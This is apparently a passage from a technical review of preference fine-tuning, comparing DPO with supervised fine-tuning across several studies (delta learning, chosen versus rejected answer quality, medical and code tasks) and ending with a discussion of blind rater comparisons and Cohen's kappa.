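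With β at 0.1, the factor β/2 makes the gradient 20 times smaller than that of SFT. This matters little in practice because AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

### Where the approximation needs a small β

At the first update the policy equals the reference, so z is 0 for every pair and the match with SFT is exact. After that, the approximation holds only while z, which is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, stays small. With β at 0.1, if the chosen answer's log-ratio exceeds the rejected answer's by 10, the true weight is 0.27 and the linear approximation gives 0.25. If the difference is 50, the true weight is 0.007 and the approximation gives −0.75, which would reverse the update. A 500-token chosen answer could reach that difference if each of its tokens gained only 0.1 in log-probability. A small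 β helps, but does not guarantee a good approximation for long answers late in training.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the result still holds at a larger β, because the correction to the push on the chosen answers is probably positive. They reason that the model's own samples will tend to have the higher implicit reward. Early in training, though, the chosen answers seem more likely to have the higher reward, because a small SFT-like step raises their average log-probability but, to a first approximation, leaves that of the model's own samples unchanged. The correction would then weaken the push, most of all on chosen answers that had already gained probability.

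Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved a version that needs no approximation. SPIN, a self-play method from 2024, pairs the target answers in an SFT dataset with the model's own answers. They replaced its logistic loss with a linear one, which gives every pair the same weight throughout training and makes the expected gradient equal to that of SFT. This also removes the pull towards the reference, which came only from differences in weight.

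The proof assumes that the rejected answers always come from the current model. SPIN samples them once per round, so they go out of date as the model trains. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that a pair stops affecting training when the model's answer becomes identical to the target. They found that target answers could end up with higher implicit rewards than the model's answers but lower probabilities. Their variant, T-SPIN, drops the reference policy and adds a second comparison, which treats the current model's answers as better than the initial model's. They report that, on two 7-billion-parameter models, T-SPIN with a quarter of the target answers matched SFT with all of them. T-SPIN changes too much at once for this result to show what the rejected answers contributed, but the result suggests that self-generated answers can help when target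 answers are scarce.

If training amounts to imitation, the answers it imitates limit what it can achieve. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reaches this conclusion about self-play methods in general, and Pan and colleagues reach it about online DPO with fixed chosen answers.

### The test on an 8-billion-parameter model

Pan and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, and gathered several answers to each from existing datasets and Mistral models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, scored the answers. For each prompt, the researchers kept five answers, labelled best, high, medium, low and worst.

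They then compared continued SFT on the best answers with online DPO, which used the same answers as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. DPO ran with β at 0.1. The table gives their UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs, with two ordinary offline DPO runs of theirs for comparison.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
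| Continued SFT on best answers | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO, best against the model's own | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Offline DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Offline DPO, best against high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed opponent, adjusted for answer length. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

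Continued SFT and online DPO scored within a point of each other on every test except AlpacaEval 2, where online DPO led by 1.8. On Open Assistant 2, the AlpacaEval scores were 18.7 for SFT and 19.0 for online DPO, and no other test differed by more than 0.6. Both methods also lowered MMLU there, from 62.1 to 60.4 with SFT and 60.6 with online DPO, and IFEval, from 74.3 to 71.5 with SFT and 71.8 with online DPO. This similarity across tests supports the theory better than any one score. Online DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons, so it may have a small real advantage, but the published averages don't include any measure of the spread between runs.

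### Fixed pairs give a different result

The near-equivalence does not extend to ordinary offline DPO. With the best answers as chosen and the worst as rejected, offline DPO beat continued SFT by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. It led by less than a point on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2, so the AlpacaEval 2 scores that Pan and colleagues emphasise reflect little of the difference. The Open Assistant 2 results show smaller leads of 2.4 points on MMLU, 0.8 on IFEval and 1.5 on TruthfulQA.

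All three methods used the same prompts and chosen answers. The SFT runs had twice the peak learning rate of the DPO runs, which could explain part of why they did worse, but the online and offline DPO runs shared their main settings. The rejected answers are therefore the most likely cause of the gap between those two. A reward model had ranked the worst answers last, so they gave information about what to avoid, whereas the model's own answers had not been judged.

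The effect of fixed rejected answers also does not cancel out. Training reuses the same ones on every pass, even if the model would now rarely write them, and *Rethinking DPO* argues that the push to make them less likely can dominate the update. This does not conflict with the theorem, which concerns answers the current model has just written.

Judging the model's own answers may make them useful again. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each of a sample of prompts, and the reward model picked the best. The better of that answer and the existing chosen answer became the new chosen answer, and the other became the rejected one. Changing 10% of the pairs this way raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 58.6 to 56.7. With weaker chosen answers, the AlpacaEval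 gain was only 1.9 points. Part of the gain may come from better chosen answers, since some of the model's answers replaced the existing ones.

### How much does each side of the pair matter?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. In their first experiment, they varied the quality of one answer in each pair at a time. The table shows how much each UltraFeedback score changed when the chosen answer went from low quality to the best (with the worst answer always rejected), and when the rejected answer went from high quality to the worst (with the best answer always chosen).

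| Change in the pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen answers | +10.7 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| Worse rejected answers | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.4 | +3.5 | +1.4 |

The chosen answers clearly mattered more on AlpacaEval 2. The gap was smaller on the other tests, and on IFEval and GSM8K the rejected answers mattered slightly more. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the average reward score changed by 4.0 points for the chosen answers and 5.3 for the rejected ones. The researchers report no steady trend as the rejected answers changed, which is true of Open Assistant 2 but not of UltraFeedback, where scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rose at every step as the rejected answers got worse.

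Improving the chosen answers while keeping the worst ones as rejected also widens the gap between them, so a second experiment separated the two effects. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was held roughly constant. Widening the gap with worse rejected answers, while keeping the chosen answers constant, added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Per point of reward score, changing the chosen answers added 2.3 to 4.0 AlpacaEval points, and changing the rejected ones added 0.3 to 0.9.

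The effect of a larger gap is easily confused with the effect of better chosen answers. Among the high-quality datasets, the one with a large gap scored 4.6 points more than the one with a small gap, but its chosen answers were also slightly better. Swapping the rejected answers between the two datasets shows that the better chosen answers account for 3.2 of the 4.6 points and the rejected answers for 1.4.

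One possible reason for the imbalance is that DPO's optimum depends on the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution. If two sets of rejected answers differ only in kinds of answer that are rare among the chosen ones, the ratio is low for those kinds in both cases, and the resulting models are similar. Making an already bad answer worse therefore adds little. This reasoning does not apply to a rejected answer that shares most of its content with the chosen one but contains a single error, and grouping rejected answers by reward score does not separate the two cases.

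The quality labels come from a reward model, not human raters. Pan and colleagues say they chose this because they needed one scale for answers from many sources. They also took 10,000 prompts on which the reward model and a language-model judge disagreed, and DPO worked better on the reward model's selections than on the judge's. This shows that the scores are useful for choosing training data, but not that people would rank the answers the same way. AlpacaEval 2 also uses a model in place of human raters, so part of the large effect on that test may come from preferences that its judge shares with the reward model.

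### Earlier evidence on poor chosen answers

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, identified poor chosen answers as a bottleneck. They argued that a bad answer marked as chosen does more damage than a good answer marked as rejected, because training raises the bad answer's probability at the expense of better ones, whereas a model trained against one good answer can still write many others.

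One experiment used a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and two datasets. In the high-quality set, the chosen answer was the best of 16 samples. In the mixed set, half the prompts had only two samples, and the better one became the chosen answer. DPO did worse on the mixed set than on the high-quality set, while RLHF with a separate reward model did about equally well on both.

Their remedy, filtered DPO, checks every pair before each pass through the data. The current model writes an answer to the prompt, and if a reward model scores it above the chosen answer, the method permanently drops the pair. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, filtered DPO on the mixed set matched ordinary DPO on the high-quality set. The researchers then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two public datasets from Anthropic, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They kept the original answers, which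 they treated as high quality, for a quarter of the data and had the SFT model write the rest. GPT-4o preferred the filtered model's answers to the SFT model's in 62.8% of comparisons on helpfulness, against 54.3% for ordinary DPO. On harmlessness, the figures were 94.4% and 89.1%.

The filter makes sense for imitation, because a chosen answer worse than what the model already writes is a poor target. But it can also discard useful pairs, since a weak chosen answer may still be better than its rejected partner in a way the model can learn from.

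### Tasks with only two possible answers

DPO also adds little when the rejected answer follows automatically from the chosen one. In Feng and Yang's test of GPT-2 on pairs of questions, for example, the correct label was the chosen answer and the other label was the rejected one. SFT, DPO and the two combined scored within 0.6 points of one another.

Let p be the probability of the correct label, so that the wrong label has probability 1 − p, and let s = log[p/(1 − p)]. The SFT loss, −log p, can then be written in terms of s. Feng and Yang give their DPO loss without a reference policy, which makes the two losses:

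$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \sigma(s), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta s)$$

When β is 1, the two losses are identical. At any other value, both still fall only when s rises, that is, when the correct label becomes more probable. Including a reference policy would subtract a constant from s for each example, but both losses would still fall only when s rises.

The DPO and supervised fine-tuning losses can have different effects when there is a third possible answer, as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) also shows. Probability taken from the rejected answer can then go to the third answer, whereas with only two labels it has to go to the correct one.

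Feng and Yang set β to 0.2, so their losses weighted the examples differently. SFT gives an example with p = 0.95 only a tenth of the weight it gives one with p = 0.5. With their DPO loss, the ratio is about seven tenths, so DPO puts relatively more weight on examples that the model already gets right. This made little difference to accuracy. Each result comes from a single run, and the same 40,430 examples were used both to choose the best saved version of the model and to score it. The standard error of each score is about 0.15 percentage points, so the 0.18-point gain from adding DPO to SFT is weak evidence of any improvement.

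Their other task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, is close to the setting of the theorem. The chosen answers were Shakespeare's own lines and the rejected ones were GPT-2's continuations, although the researchers generated these before training and filtered them by similarity to the original. With 97 pairs, DPO scored 41.94 on a measure of textual overlap with the original, 0.19 points above SFT. With 65 pairs on new prompts, the gain was 0.28 points. A third set, with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, gave no improvement. Repeated sampling from the SFT model alone gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, so neither gain exceeds one standard deviation of sampling noise, and the datasets are too small to establish whether DPO helps on this task.

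## When the rejected answer adds information

Chosen-only SFT can improve a model only if the chosen answers are better than what the model already writes. A direct way to test what the rejected answers add is therefore to use chosen answers that are no better than the model's own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran several such experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesise that preference training on pairs with a consistent difference in quality (the delta) can improve a model even when both answers are weak.

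They first removed the stronger sources from UltraFeedback, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between two models' answers. The best remaining source was Vicuna-33B, rated 1,091. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated 1,176, on the remaining data, once with SFT on the chosen answers and once with DPO on the pairs.

In a second experiment, the same Llama model wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The chosen answers therefore could not be better than what the larger model already produced. As a control, Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs, marking the smaller model's answers as chosen. The averages in the table cover eight benchmarks.

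| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
| SFT on weaker models' chosen answers | 56.1 | 8.9 | 59.9 | 77.9 |
| DPO on weaker models' pairs | 64.5 | 26.3 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 | 24.3 | 76.3 | 82.9 |
| DPO, its own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | 25.7 | 80.0 | 84.2 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 | 22.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 |

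In the first experiment, DPO improved the model by only 0.6 points, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from SFT making the model worse. The SFT runs also used higher learning rates than the DPO runs, which may have added to the harm.

The second experiment is more informative about the rejected answers. SFT on the model's own answers lowered the average, so the chosen answers alone cannot explain the gain from DPO. Reversing the pairs turned the gain into a loss, so the gain also depends on which answer in each pair is marked as chosen. The 0.4-point gain is small enough that the experiment needs repeating, but the 1.1-point difference between the original and reversed pairs is harder to attribute to chance.

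### Matching a dataset built with much stronger models

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on a full post-training recipe. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers from many models, some with over 70 billion parameters, and paid for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family, without comparing the answers. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks, on which the checkpoint averaged 57.2 before DPO.

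| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many models | 63.0 |

The pairs from the two smallest Qwen models are the clearest case. The model that wrote the chosen answers scored 11.4 points below the checkpoint, yet DPO on its answers raised the checkpoint's score by 2.1 points. The top score, 63.4, is harder to interpret because it is the best of five runs with different random seeds, although the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best seed. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, against the checkpoint's 31.2, so some of the gain could come from imitating a model that is better at maths. Imitation is a less likely explanation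 for the result with Llama pairs on GSM8K, where the checkpoint rose from 76.0 to 81.5 although the chosen answers came from a model that scored 75.7.

Labelling by model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the best-performing pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. The method also worked on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its developers' own preference data.

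### How good the chosen answer has to be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to separate the effect of the chosen answers' quality from that of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5.

SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the Tülu checkpoint, and it helped more the stronger that model was. DPO helped with chosen answers from every size of model, at least with the best choice of rejected answer. The gain was smaller when the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, but once the chosen answers were about as good as the checkpoint's own, better ones added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. However, the checkpoint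 had already had SFT on human-written and GPT-4o answers, so further SFT may have had less to add.

Performance rose with the average difference in score between the chosen and rejected answers until that difference reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data and the best of the small-model datasets were both past that point, which may be why they gave similar results.

Training on two of the datasets made the checkpoint worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model, while the rejected answers came from the 32-billion-parameter model in one and the 14-billion-parameter model in the other. The chosen and rejected answers both became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because DPO then makes the model less likely to produce behaviour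 it would benefit from copying.

Training on the difference between two models can also weaken a particular skill if the larger model is worse at it. The checkpoint's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. The 3B model scored lower on resisting jailbreaks than the 1.5B model, at 57.6 against 71.1. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the checkpoint's score, to 79.1, so the prompts that the two datasets share probably account for part of the fall.

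### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and its true label, 0 or 1, depends on which side of a plane it falls. A direction, θ*, defines that plane, and the student and two teachers each have a direction that defines their own. Each model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and θ*. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, and 90° gives 50%, the same as guessing.

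For each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen answer and the worse teacher's is the rejected one. Training uses a simplified loss equal to the log-probability of the rejected label minus that of the chosen one. This loss omits DPO's weights and reference policy.

1. If the teachers give the same label, the two pushes cancel and the student does not move. Only their disagreements have any effect.
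2. Averaged over all inputs, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions, θ_c − θ_r, with both scaled to length 1.
3. Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the teachers' angles to θ*. The part of the move that points along θ* is α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however poor it is.
4. The rest of the move comes from the teachers' errors. It does harm mainly when it lines up with errors the student already makes, and in a space with many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

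Early training improves the student if the useful part outweighs the harmful part:

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, \langle e_0, e_\Delta \rangle$$

Here α_0 is the cosine of the angle between the student's direction and θ*. The vector e_0 is the part of the student's direction that is perpendicular to θ*, and e_Δ is the perpendicular part of the difference between the teachers, so their dot product measures how far the errors line up. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy this condition once d exceeds 2,000.

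The improvement the theorem guarantees can be tiny. With the same three accuracies, if all three models' errors are perpendicular to one another, stopping at the best point raises the student from 80% to only 80.2%, and unlimited training leaves it at about 57%, below both teachers. If the worse teacher's errors point in the same direction as the better teacher's, most of them cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach 87%. That may be one reason to take both answers from the same model family, since related models are more likely to share mistakes. SFT on the better teacher's labels doesn't subtract any errors, and would eventually lower the student to 70%.

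### Extrapolation and the limit on imitation

These results seem to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answers largely determines how well DPO works. The source of the rejected answers accounts for much of this conflict.

DPO's optimum depends on the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution. The earlier formula assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent. This fits delta learning well, because two models write their answers separately and the label depends only on which model wrote each answer.

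Suppose the model in training makes a certain kind of mistake in 10% of its answers, and the model that wrote the chosen answers makes it in 20%. The table shows how often the trained model would make the mistake at each method's optimum, with β = 1 (the numbers are invented).

| Mistakes in the rejected answers | After SFT on the chosen answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% |
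| 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the chosen answers contain twice as many mistakes as the model's own, so SFT doubles its error rate. DPO more than halves it, because the mistake is less common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. In the second row, the mistake is equally common in both, so DPO changes nothing. In the last row, the rejected answers are like the model's own, so DPO gives the same result as SFT, and the chosen answers limit what the model can achieve.

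Only the last row is the special case where DPO and SFT have the same optimum, with β set to 1 and rejected answers drawn from the reference policy. Outside that case and the similar one where rejected answers are sampled from the current model, DPO can make the model exaggerate whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, beyond what the chosen answers show.

Geng and colleagues' loss divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens. For a 700-token answer, roughly the average in their data, their β of 5 or 10 is therefore equivalent to an ordinary β of about 0.007 to 0.014. A β this small puts the optimum far beyond the point where real runs stop.

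The formula does not predict the harm from pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion one. If those models made the mistake in 2% and 4% of their answers, the optimum with β at 1 would still lower the student's rate from 10% to about 5%. The fall in performance must come from the path training takes, and displacement is a plausible cause. The formula also does not distinguish quality from other differences between the two sources. In a separate experiment by Geng and colleagues with bold headings, the trained model used far more of them than either answer did.

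### Later tests of delta learning

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a reasoning model, the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron. The chosen solutions to maths problems came from a 7-billion-parameter model called s1, and the rejected ones came from its 3-billion-parameter version. SFT on the chosen solutions made Nemotron worse, while DPO on the pairs made it better. DPO on pairs of solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, produced a similar gain. Each of those pairs contained one solution that reached the right answer and one that did not.

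Taking the chosen solutions from stronger models barely changed the maths scores, but it steadily improved results on science questions and programming, which were not in the training data. Lee and colleagues suggest that Nemotron was already too good at maths to improve much.

Lee and colleagues also sorted solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model by whether the final answer was right, then trained on each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers as chosen and rejected. Nemotron averaged about 71.1% on maths before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. It improved even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But some of the gain may not depend on which answer is better. Training on pairs with the chosen and rejected labels assigned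 at random would help to separate these explanations.

The method has also failed in several later experiments. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs that ranked the responses of a 7-billion-parameter search-trained model above those of a 3-billion-parameter one. This lowered the Qwen3 model's score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several facts. The size-based labels were also hard to check. On the study's search tasks and reasoning problems, the two responses could be separated using the known correct answer in only about a fifth of the pairs. Among those, the label was right 85 to 89% of the time for search but only about two thirds of the time for reasoning.

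Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) present a more systematic challenge in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a preference dataset in which a language-model judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the chosen answers with those of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected answers with those of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. All six models they trained, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, improved on average with the original data. With the replacement pairs, half got worse, and the others stayed the same or gained much less. For OLMo 2 1B, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on answers from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average, across several such pairs.

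Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as in quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a fraction p_r. Someone who guessed the label from the bullet points alone would be right with probability:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the other in 30%, this happens 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not reduce this figure, so DPO can lower its loss by making the trained model use more bullet points. If answers come from many models, the same model can supply the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in another, and some of these habits average out. Adding more generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models that Curci and colleagues tested.

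This does not fully explain why Geng and colleagues did so well with a single pair of generators, including on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The two studies differed in their students, generators and amount of tuning. Some of the pairs that Curci and colleagues used also came from two models much stronger than the student, and Geng and colleagues too saw failures with such pairs.

Developers have nevertheless adopted the method, including for the Olmo 3 pairs described earlier. According to Curci and colleagues, the Olmo 3 developers found that these pairs complemented pairs ranked by a judge.

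### Fixed answers and open-ended ones in medicine

The studies above used general benchmarks. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on clinical tasks, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They ran SFT first, then started DPO from the best SFT model, with the same prompts and chosen answers.

In a rule-based classification task, Llama and Mistral had to distinguish descriptions of urinary tract infections from cases with white blood cells in the urine but no symptoms. SFT raised the F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) from 0.63 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.73 to 0.97 for Mistral. Applying DPO after SFT made no significant difference.

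On open-ended questions from medical licensing exams, DPO did help:

| Correct answers | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7% | 22% |
| After SFT | 28% | 33% |
| After SFT and DPO | 36% | 40% |

At least two physicians graded each answer to the 410 test questions, and they agreed on 97.2% of them. Both gains from DPO were statistically significant. The rejected answers were wrong options from the original multiple-choice exam, and the models did not see these options in the open-ended version. Exam writers choose wrong options that are tempting, so the models plausibly learned from them which mistakes to avoid.

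Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, while contrasting examples let a model recognise more complex patterns. Their results on sorting patient messages do not fit this explanation well. DPO raised Llama's F1 score from 0.58 to 0.74 for choosing whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply, and from 0.79 to 0.91 for judging urgency. Mistral's urgency score fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.85. Each decision had only two options, so the rejected answer could not have added information, and Llama's gains must come from extra training or DPO's different weighting of examples.

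The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the exam questions. DPO was a second stage of training and took two to four times as many GPU-hours as SFT. Savage and colleagues stopped SFT when its validation error levelled off, so more SFT might not have helped much, but a run with a second SFT stage would have tested this.

The summarisation results are weaker evidence. DPO raised the average rating of summaries of hospital discharge notes from 4.21 to 4.34 out of 5 for Llama, and from 3.98 to 4.08 for Mistral. GPT-4 gave these ratings and also wrote the chosen summaries, while an older Llama model wrote the rejected ones. A model could therefore score higher by learning to write more like GPT-4, without its summaries being more useful to a doctor.

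### One best answer or many

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* proposes a different criterion for when to add DPO. SFT should be enough when a test can confirm that an answer is as good as it can be, such as a program that passes every check. When a better answer than the chosen one may exist, such as a faster program, adding DPO should help the model find it. The study trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on six kinds of code preference and tested them mainly on 500 programming problems. The table counts the models that scored higher with SFT followed by DPO than with SFT alone.

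| Preference | Models that improved when DPO followed SFT |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0 of 6 |
| Security | 3 of 6 |
| Freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor structure) | 0 of 6 |
| Efficiency | 4 of 6 |
| Simplicity | 1 of 6 |
| Conciseness | 4 of 6 |

Security has its own benchmark. For the other preferences, a model gets credit for a problem if at least one of its five programs passes every test and meets the preference in question.

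The first three rows broadly support the proposal, but the last three give it only partial support. The simplicity result goes against it, although the study's summary says that SFT followed by DPO was best on all three. On efficiency, four models improved by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500, while one of the others lost 2.6 points. DPO had a clearer effect among programs that already passed the tests, where all six models wrote concise ones more often. It seems to have strengthened the preference while sometimes making the programs less reliable.

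The study also trained each model with DPO alone, starting from the same point as SFT. SFT scored higher for every model on all six preferences. For most of these tasks, the chosen programs came from human programmers or from models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, and had passed the tests. The experiments with Qwen models also suggest imitation would work better in this situation, because the chosen answers were much better than what the students could write.

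### Chosen answers from a similar model

The original DPO experiments covered the opposite situation. Unlike DPO, Rafailov and colleagues' chosen-only SFT baseline, Preferred-FT, brought no significant gain on Reddit summaries. The summaries that people had compared came from a model trained in much the same way as the starting model. Even the chosen ones were close to what the starting model could already write, so imitating them added little.

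In their dialogue test, DPO started from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model already fine-tuned on the chosen answers. DPO was the only compute-efficient method in the comparison whose answers GPT-4 preferred to the held-out chosen ones. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers from the chosen-only model and using a reward model to pick the best. As in the medical study, DPO had the benefit of an extra training stage, but this is an early example of a model producing better answers than the kind it was trained to prefer.

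### When to expect a gain from pairs

Rejected answers are most likely to add something to SFT under these conditions:

- The model already writes answers about as good as the chosen ones, or SFT on them has stopped helping. If the chosen answers are much better, SFT should come first.
- The rejected answer shows a mistake that nobody could infer from the chosen answer. A tempting wrong diagnosis does this, but the other label in a two-way choice does not.
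- The chosen answers are better in the respect that matters, and no incidental habit separates the two sides as reliably. Two fixed models often fail this condition, and using more models can help.
- The rejected answers are not far better than the model's own, since DPO may then suppress behaviour worth keeping.

A developer can test whether the pairs add anything by training three small models from the same checkpoint: one with SFT on the chosen answers, one with DPO on the pairs, and one with DPO on the same pairs reversed. If the reversed pairs help as much as the originals, the preference labels are not the source of the improvement.

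## What blinding removes and what rater agreement measures

Besides hiding the source of each answer and randomising the order afresh for each pair, a full blind comparison has three more parts:

- Several raters judge each pair without seeing one another's choices.
- Raters can call the two answers equal.
- Raters can say that both answers fail.

Hiding which model wrote each answer stops raters from favouring a model they expect to be better, provided they can't recognise it from patterns such as ending every answer with a question.

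Showing answers in random order keeps position bias from favouring either model. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an older psychology experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Suppose raters take the left-hand answer without thinking 20% of the time, and otherwise prefer model A's answer 70% of the time. Model A wins 76% of comparisons if it is always on the left and 56% if it is always on the right. With random order it wins 66%, because the careless choices remain as noise and pull the win rate from 70% towards 50%.

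The option to call a tie matters because ties are common. MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each judged by two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two crowdworkers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), about 26% of its individual judgements were ties. If raters had had to pick a side, many of those labels would have been close to random, and DPO would have treated them like any other preference.

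A "both fail" option lets raters reject two bad answers instead of choosing the less bad one. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when models should use remembered preferences, two annotators could select any number of acceptable replies, including none. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and at least one found none in 46.

Blinding leaves everything in the answers visible, including length, headings, tone and whether one of them is a refusal. If raters like headings, their blind labels will favour answers with headings. Raters' tastes also affect a blind comparison used as the final test, so a model can win by writing longer answers even if they contain nothing more useful.

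### How kappa corrects for chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. Kappa compares it with the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater chose at random on every pair but kept their overall proportions.

Suppose two raters each choose the left answer half the time and agree on 70% of pairs. They would agree on 0.5² + 0.5², or 50%, by chance alone, so κ is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Raw agreement of 70% is realistic, since *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports roughly that level of consistency between its human annotators and domain experts.

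Suppose two raters agree on 82% of pairs, and each picks the longer answer 90% of the time. If they chose independently at that rate, they would also agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, so κ is 0. Once we know how often each rater picks the longer answer, one rater's choice on a pair doesn't help predict the other's.

Kappa also depends on how the dataset records the choices. If the same two raters' choices are recorded as "left" and "right" instead of "longer" and "shorter", each side wins half the time because the order is random. Expected agreement falls to 50% and κ rises to 0.64. Both figures are correct, but the second counts the raters' shared preference for longer answers as agreement. Raters who attend to little except length can therefore produce a high κ on left-or-right labels.

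Recording choices by model has the opposite effect. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that κ between language-model judges can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most comparisons. κ is undefined when both raters give every item the same label. This happened in *PairPref*, where both annotators marked all 400 preferences they checked as still valid, so p_e was 1 and the formula divided zero by zero.

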